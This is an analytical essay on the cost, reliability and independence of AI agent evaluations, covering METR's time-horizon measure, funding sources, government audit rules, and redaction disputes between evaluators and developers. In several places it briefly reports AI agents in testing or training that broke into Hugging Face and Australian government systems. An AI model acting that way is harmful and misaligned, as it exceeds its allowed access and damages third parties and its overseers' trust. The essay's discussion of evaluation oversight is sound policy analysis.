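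The Holistic Agent Leaderboard made a similar choice. By April 2026 it had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability, because its headline numbers were still too noisy. Some of the noise came from the tests themselves. Hugging Face reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. On two other benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected about 40% of runs. On tasks that agents failed, their final answers broke explicit instructions more than 60% of the time, so some failures may reflect answer format more than ability.

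Repeated runs can also reveal unreliable agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, breaks reliability into twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Hugging Face quotes its conclusion that recent gains in capability "have only yielded small improvements in reliability".

Testing for high reliability is cheap when the tasks are short. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, an evaluator needs 59 successes in a row. For a success rate of at least 99.9%, the evaluator needs nearly 3,000. If each run costs 3% of what a person would charge for the same task at $150 an hour, 3,000 runs would cost about $13,500 on one-hour tasks and $216,000 on 16-hour tasks. The runs must also cover many different tasks, because repeating one task shows only that the agent can do that task.

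The available data show little about how much room is left at a 95% success rate. The curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5 implies a 95% horizon of about two minutes, but the newer Opus 4.6 solved 94% of tasks that take people between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. Marcus himself notes the lack of data at 95% and 99%.

One reader replied to Marcus's post that a 50% success rate is enough for people who check the work, but that unsupervised commercial use requires 95% to 99.9%.

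A high success-rate threshold can mislead when testing for dangerous abilities, because one success is enough to cause harm. An agent with a 20% chance of success per run has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs. Reliability testing is worth paying for when companies are deciding which work to hand over to agents, but it can't replace tests of whether an agent can ever complete a long attack. Marcus isn't against long tasks either, since he complains that tests of a day or two leave out much of a software engineer's job, which can involve overseeing projects for months or years.

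### Are the hours worth measuring?

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that time horizons reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or threaten people's lives. If he is right, a longer suite of the same kind would more precisely estimate a number that should not influence decisions.

Part of Witkin's case comes from METR's own caveats. A program scores METR's tasks, which leaves little room for judgment. The tasks involve no other agents and rarely limit resources or punish a single mistake, and the environment hardly changes unless the agent acts on it. When Kwa and colleagues split their tasks into a messier half and a tidier half, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier ones. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

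Witkin also suspects that models have seen many of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection behind most of METR's suite, have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of those 35, eleven consist of tasks with published solutions, and another ten consist of tasks that are public but whose solutions are not.

His strongest objection concerns the people who provided the human times. METR recruited 140 engineers, mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. METR also paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than anyone else, but these may not have been enough to offset that incentive. Suppose someone earns $75 an hour on a task that takes three people an average of four hours each.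 Taking two extra hours earns them $150 more but gives up a one-in-three chance of the $300 speed bonus, which is worth $100 on average. So the bonuses don't remove the incentive to work slowly for someone who has no better use for the two hours.

Another criticism is that the 2025 suite had only 14 tasks that take one to four hours, the range in which the leading models were improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and METR's curve gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The topics were public, and many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning exercises, which developers were already training their models to do.

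A reader who responded to Witkin on Transformer objected that the graph clearly contains some signal, so people should change their beliefs somewhat rather than ignore it. The reader wanted critics to predict how far the results would carry over to other work.

The steady trend is probably the more trustworthy part of that signal. If the people in METR's pool all took 1.5 times as long as typical engineers, every horizon would be 1.5 times too long, but the doubling time would not change. A forecast from the trend would put the date when agents reach a given length about two months too early. A bias that grew with task length would also distort the trend. When one analyst refitted the relation between human time and agents' success without the shortest tasks, the slope hardly changed (−0.076 per doubling of length, compared with −0.072), but the fit was much looser (R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51).

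Witkin's evidence comes from the 2025 suite and the models of that time, and METR has since enlarged the suite. His argument is still a good reason not to base a release decision on a single model's horizon, or to pay for hundreds more tidy software tasks, but it is a weaker reason to stop measuring. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which drew on interviews, internal records and benchmark trends, avoids several of his objections but takes much more staff time per company.

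### Slowing down until tests catch up

Evaluators would also gain if agents improved more slowly. A suite that takes six months to build and can measure horizons 16 times as long as today's best would last about eight months after its release at the current pace. If horizons took twice as long to double, it would last about 23 months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities, but not a halt to training. He wants companies to take "adequate time" to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their risks. The Indian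 Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists more time for testing and evaluation among the benefits he expects. He would start international talks with narrow agreements, including one that requires tests of powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November. Its five principles are testing and auditing, risk assessments, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI-driven self-improvement, and pacing.

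*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a July letter in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, so that society has the option to buy time. They make no request about evaluations, although one signatory, Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, cites her team's cyber evaluations in a comment next to her signature. The letter does not call for a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Another signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response to a crisis.

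Governments may not cooperate on a slowdown. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the idea and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei himself thinks US companies should not slow down alone while Chinese ones are free to continue.

Elon Musk expects AI research to continue but thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would give evaluators more time with each model before customers get it. But developers would keep running the model internally, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

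Extra time also helps only if somebody acts on what the tests find. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already test models before release, and he does not see what would give those tests or an audit "any teeth". In the worked example, a test has no value if the developer would release the agent after any result. A legal rule that blocks release after a bad result would make the same test valuable without lengthening it or improving its accuracy. Outlook India reports that Amodei had already argued, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for government authority to intervene when a system poses significant risks. A rule that blocks release also makes test errors more serious, because a false alarm could keep a harmless model off the market.

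### Evaluation budgets next to training budgets

In April 2026, Hugging Face estimated that training a leading model costs $50 million to $100 million. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent $40,000 on nine models, which is less than 0.1% of the cost of one such training run. With eight attempts per task, it would cost $320,000, or 0.3% to 0.6%. The suite of 160-hour tasks in the earlier cost example would cost about $3.2 million, including computing, if it served eight models. That is about $400,000 per model, or 0.4% to 0.8% of the training cost. A suite of 400-hour tasks would cost about $1 million per model, or 1% to 2%.

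These shares are small, but that does not mean developers or evaluators should spend more. A test that cannot change a decision is a waste even at 0.01% of the training budget, while one that prevents a $200 million mistake could be worth 5% of it. The leaderboard's bill also leaves out developers' own testing, since it covers only what one outside group paid to run public benchmarks. A bigger budget would also not quickly produce more people who can design a good month-long task.

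The ratio of evaluation cost to training cost also depends on how expensive training is. The Well is a collection of 16 scientific datasets for testing models that simulate physical systems. Training one such model can take 12 hours on a single processor, while evaluating a new design on the whole collection takes 960 hours because researchers have to train it 80 times. Evaluation therefore costs 80 times as much as training one model, whereas at leading AI companies it costs a small fraction as much as training. Neither ratio measures how much another test would improve anyone's decisions.

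Evaluators could get more from the money they already spend by sharing their results. Hugging Face points out that companies, academic groups, auditors and journalists often pay separately to run overlapping models on the same benchmarks, and publish only a score. If they shared full records of their runs in a common format, others could spend their budgets on new tests. Hugging Face estimates that using each expensive run twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined.

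A $320,000 bill is a minor expense for a company that spends $50 million on one training run. But according to Hugging Face, academic groups and government AI safety institutes that want to test leading agents independently now run out of money before they reach the technical limits of their tests.

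## Who should pay, and can the results stay independent of the payer?

Outside evaluators who run short of money could most easily raise it from the companies whose agents they test. METR refuses money from those companies and relies mainly on private philanthropy, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

### Donors

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. The project funded METR's work on agents that act on their own and the research institute RAND's work on misuse, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR now lists dozens of supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, several pooled charitable funds, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office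 on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

Epoch AI is funded in a similar way. Its *Funders* page records a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, for general support. In July the same funder gave $600,000 for computing alone. In the worked example, where a run costs 3% of the human price, $600,000 would pay for testing four models on 160-hour tasks.

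The case for donors is that a foundation doesn't sell agents, so it loses nothing when a model does badly or turns out to be more dangerous than its developer claimed. It can also insist that the results be published. A donor who owns shares in an AI company, however, could lose money when the company's models do badly.

Donors can still influence an evaluator by choosing which questions to fund. Mother Jones writes that a small circle of nonprofits worried mainly about existential risk has nearly monopolized the term "AI safety". People with that worry may pay more readily for tests of dangerous abilities than for tests of ordinary usefulness. METR's record doesn't look one-sided, though. Its 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and skeptics seized on the result as proof that AI was overhyped, according to an Indian Express profile of the group.

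Money also limits whom an evaluator can hire. In a fundraising post, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote that the main constraint on METR's research was growing its team, and that fundraising limited recruiting because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. Long tests make hiring harder because they need people who can design and check a month of expert work, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

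In that post Barnes also said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. But METR now states on its website that it cannot accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction.

METR's *Featured Research* states that the group takes no compensation for risk assessments but has received free access and tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, among others. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives because several companies also provide it for research not tied to any particular evaluation.

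An evaluator that refuses companies' money depends more on their free computing credits as tasks get longer. METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR used the free tokens mostly to analyze data. At 40 hours a week and $150 an hour, the labor would be worth about $165,000, and donors paid for it. For a suite of long tasks, computing is the larger expense. Running eight models on the 160-hour suite would cost about $1 million if a run costs 3% of the human price, and $3.5 million at 10%. A computing grant like Epoch AI's removes the dependence on companies' credits for as long as it lasts.

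### Public money and public rules

Governments have the clearest reason to pay. Everyone benefits from knowing what an agent can do, including people who never buy one, so no single buyer has a reason to cover the full cost. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which supports METR.

A public evaluator also has conflicts of interest. The government that funds it may want AI companies to invest in the country, may use their models, and can cut the budget after an awkward finding. The risk of such a cut is smaller if governments fund outside groups as well as an in-house institute, and if evaluators get money from more than one government. METR already receives funding from both the UK government and the European Union.

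Unlike a donor, a government can also compel developers to give access to their models. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not settle whether it complies with the law, or to investigate risks on a European scale. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover for refusing. Developers of the models with the greatest risks must also test them at their own expense. The Act does not set a minimum length for test tasks, and it creates no levy to fund the Commission's evaluations, so a month-long test would compete with other public spending for money.

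The US federal arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation, reports that the accord contains no clear instructions for how reviewers should do this work. A company could therefore keep its pledge without commissioning any long tests. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for auditors to have full independence, broad access to models and protection from retaliation by the companies.

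Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audited company normally pays for a required audit, as in financial reporting. An annual auditor can examine whether a company responds to alerts, keeps proper records and follows its own safety policy. But annual audits can't replace testing each new model. Between two audits, the leader on Epoch AI's index would change about seven times, and time horizons would grow tenfold at the current pace. An audit can also consist entirely of reading documents.

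California lawmakers proposed two other designs in 2025. That year's version of SB 813 called for the state's attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models, and for certified developers to get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. The bills complement each other. Legal protection makes a certificate valuable, so if developers can choose among certifiers, each certifier has a reason to be a little more lenient than the others. A public register would help only if someone acts on the complaints.

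In November, Mother Jones reported that audit requirements were still slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress. Until those requirements are in place, companies decide how much access groups such as METR get.

### Developers as clients

Developers have the money, their products create the risk, and they already pay for their own testing and hire outside firms to help. Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the developer.

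Repeat business gives an evaluator a reason to soften its reports, even if the developer never asks it to. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $400,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, publishing it costs the evaluator an expected $600,000.

Contracts can restrict evaluators more directly. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Amodei had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications.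 Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied wanting to approve full texts. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

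Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A large consulting firm with thousands of clients can charge the company it evaluates without depending on it financially. A small specialist firm with two or three AI companies as customers probably can't, though such firms may have more of the skills that long tests require.

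Developers could also test one another. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies nearly agreed to do this. A rival has the expertise and computing power, and a motive to find faults. But it also has a motive to exaggerate them or to learn how the other's model works, and two companies that test each other every few months may start to go easy on each other.

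### Customers and insurers

Customers pay for evaluation indirectly, through the price of the product, and some try agents on their own work before buying. They have good reason to want accurate results because they bear the losses when agents fail. But the benefit of a test is divided among many customers. The invented month-long test in the previous section was worth $5.3 million and cost about $2.3 million. If the damage it prevents would fall evenly on 1,000 customers, each would gain about $5,300, and none would pay for the test alone.

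An insurer could solve this by adding up the gains across customers. One that covered 500 of those customers would save $2.65 million in expected claims, slightly more than the tests cost. One that covered 100 would save $530,000 and would pay for the tests only as part of a group. An insurer also has a reason to want accurate tests, since it pays more claims if they are too lenient and loses customers to competitors if they are too harsh.

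However, an insurer has a financial interest only in the harms its policies cover. Hugging Face and the Australian government were not using the OpenAI agents that broke into their systems, and the agents were in testing or training, so a policy sold to an agent's users would not have covered the harm. An insurer also has little reason to spend money preventing a catastrophe larger than it could pay out. It would probably keep its results private too, since knowing which agents are safe gives it an advantage over other insurers.

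Liability law could fix part of the problem. If developers had to compensate anyone harmed by their agents, including during internal use, their insurers would want to know how those agents behave on long tasks. This would work for harms common enough to price, such as faulty code or leaked data. But insurers have no past claims to base premiums on for rare, very large harms, so they would have to rely on the same uncertain tests as everyone else.

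### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. That access makes the evaluator's work possible and its reports important, so a company that can withdraw it has influence similar to a paying client's.

In October, Anthropic divided this access into three tiers. According to Reuters, evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's risk report, started in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Its six staff members have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data,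 legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking oversight, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Mother Jones considers the arrangement far from the independence standards for bank examiners. Examiners work for a public authority and banks cannot refuse them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

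Bank examiners keep most of their detailed findings confidential, but the regulator they work for can order a bank to change its practices. METR has no such power. It can influence Anthropic mainly by informing the public, so a redaction reduces its influence more than the same secrecy would reduce a bank examiner's.

METR's November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public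 would have to trust METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat that the information was commercially sensitive, and that explaining what drove the speedup could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

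The second reason is serious, since a recipe for faster AI research is dangerous knowledge. But it supports the same redactions as the commercial reason, and a reader can't tell which reason led to any particular redaction. Mother Jones also notes that OpenAI published richer data about its own research later that month. OpenAI may have had less to hide, because it found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Someone with no commercial interest, such as a government body that can keep secrets, could read the full version and judge whether the redactions go further than safety requires.

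Anthropic made the November redactions under terms that predate the October agreement and let it redact any non-public information. McCandlish described that assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators' work. The new agreement's narrower categories may let METR publish more, depending on how Anthropic interprets them. For example, Anthropic could decide either way on whether details of a training method are part of a model's architecture.

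METR has disclosed several other pressures. Anthropic offered one of the November report's co-authors a job during the project, and the co-author declined. METR's updated policy would now require that person to withdraw from the work. METR said that none of its employees held equity in Anthropic at the time, but it had acknowledged in May that some "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". A METR staff member told Mother Jones that the group considers it extremely important to minimize such pressures, and that this is why it takes no money from AI companies and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations.

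Access has not kept METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These are good signs, though published criticism can't show whether an evaluator softened or omitted something else.

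OpenAI's agreements of November 16 limit what its four assessors can examine or publish. As quoted by thezvi, Apollo Research may publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce, another assessor, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR proposed a broader scope for its first assessment, but OpenAI limited it to misaligned behavior in one large training run. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

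Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired consider the agreements a retreat from that promise and say the structure makes it easy to keep things hidden. Thezvi agrees that the terms fall short but welcomes the work as a first step. He is most doubtful about Goodfire, whose arrangement looks to him much like contract work. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

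RBC-Ukraine writes that OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an earlier outside report, on the Hugging Face attack, and removed non-public information from it. The researchers maintained that their main conclusions were unaffected. Changes of emphasis are harder to disclose than redactions because they leave no gap in the text.

### Separating the payer from the choice of evaluator

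A levy would let developers pay without choosing who tests them. Each developer would pay a fixed share of some measure of its activity to a public or independent body. That body would assign evaluators and pay them the same fee whatever they find. Bank supervision in the United States partly works this way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines national banks and gets most of its budget from fees it charges them.

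A 1% levy on training costs could pay for long tests. Leading models cost $50 million to $100 million to train, so a levy on eight of them would raise $4 million to $8 million. Excluding the cost of writing the tasks, that would cover the 160-hour suite in the worked example and, at the upper end, a 400-hour one. A levy on training would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which a charge on releases would miss. Companies could still lobby over the rate, and revenue would fall if they trained fewer models, even though existing models would still need testing.

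A pooled fund does something similar without a law. Several of METR's donors already give through pools, and companies could too. If a company that supplies 10% of a pool leaves in anger, the evaluators lose 10% of their money, whereas they would lose all of it if that company were their only client. Credits are harder to pool than cash. The company that runs a model can see who is using it, even if the credits come from a neutral fund, and evaluators would still need its permission to test an unreleased model.

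An auditing body could add spot checks. If the first evaluator had wrongly scored a fifth of the 180 runs in the example, a second evaluator who rescored the records of 18 randomly chosen runs would have a 98% chance of finding at least one error. The risk of being caught gives an evaluator a reason to be accurate even when the developer pays.

Checks like this require an agreed right answer, which exists for a program's output but not for most questions about risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the science of loss-of-control risk is young, companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, wants companies to publish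 the evidence so that outsiders can debate it and standards can develop. On this view, even a fully financially independent auditor would be giving an opinion that nobody else could test. Her argument applies less to the length of tasks an agent can complete, which evaluators at least know how to score.

### Sharing what one payer has bought

A published record of an evaluation lets others check the result without paying to run it again. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, has built a shared format for these records called Every Eval Ever. According to Hugging Face, the format specifies what information must accompany a result and comes with software that checks submissions and converts logs from common testing tools, including the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. Dozens of contributors have added results to a public collection.

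Sharing full evaluation logs affects independence as well as cost. Published scores often leave out the harness, the instructions and the random seed, so readers can't check whether a paying developer got a favorable setup. Hugging Face warns that without shared or subsidized evaluation, "whoever can pay for the evaluation gets to write the leaderboard". With the full logs, a university group that couldn't afford the runs could rescore them, look for cheating or find faulty tasks.

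Reuse would save the most on long tests, but publication also does the most damage to them. A transcript of a successful 160-hour run contains a solution, and once it is public, developers' training data may include it. If it does, the task measures memory more than ability, and the suite loses $72,000 worth of baselines for each task spoiled this way. METR keeps its tasks private for that reason. Evaluators could instead share complete records with one another under confidentiality agreements, publish only scores and settings at first, and release the transcripts when agents have outgrown the suite. At the present pace, outsiders would wait months for the transcripts.
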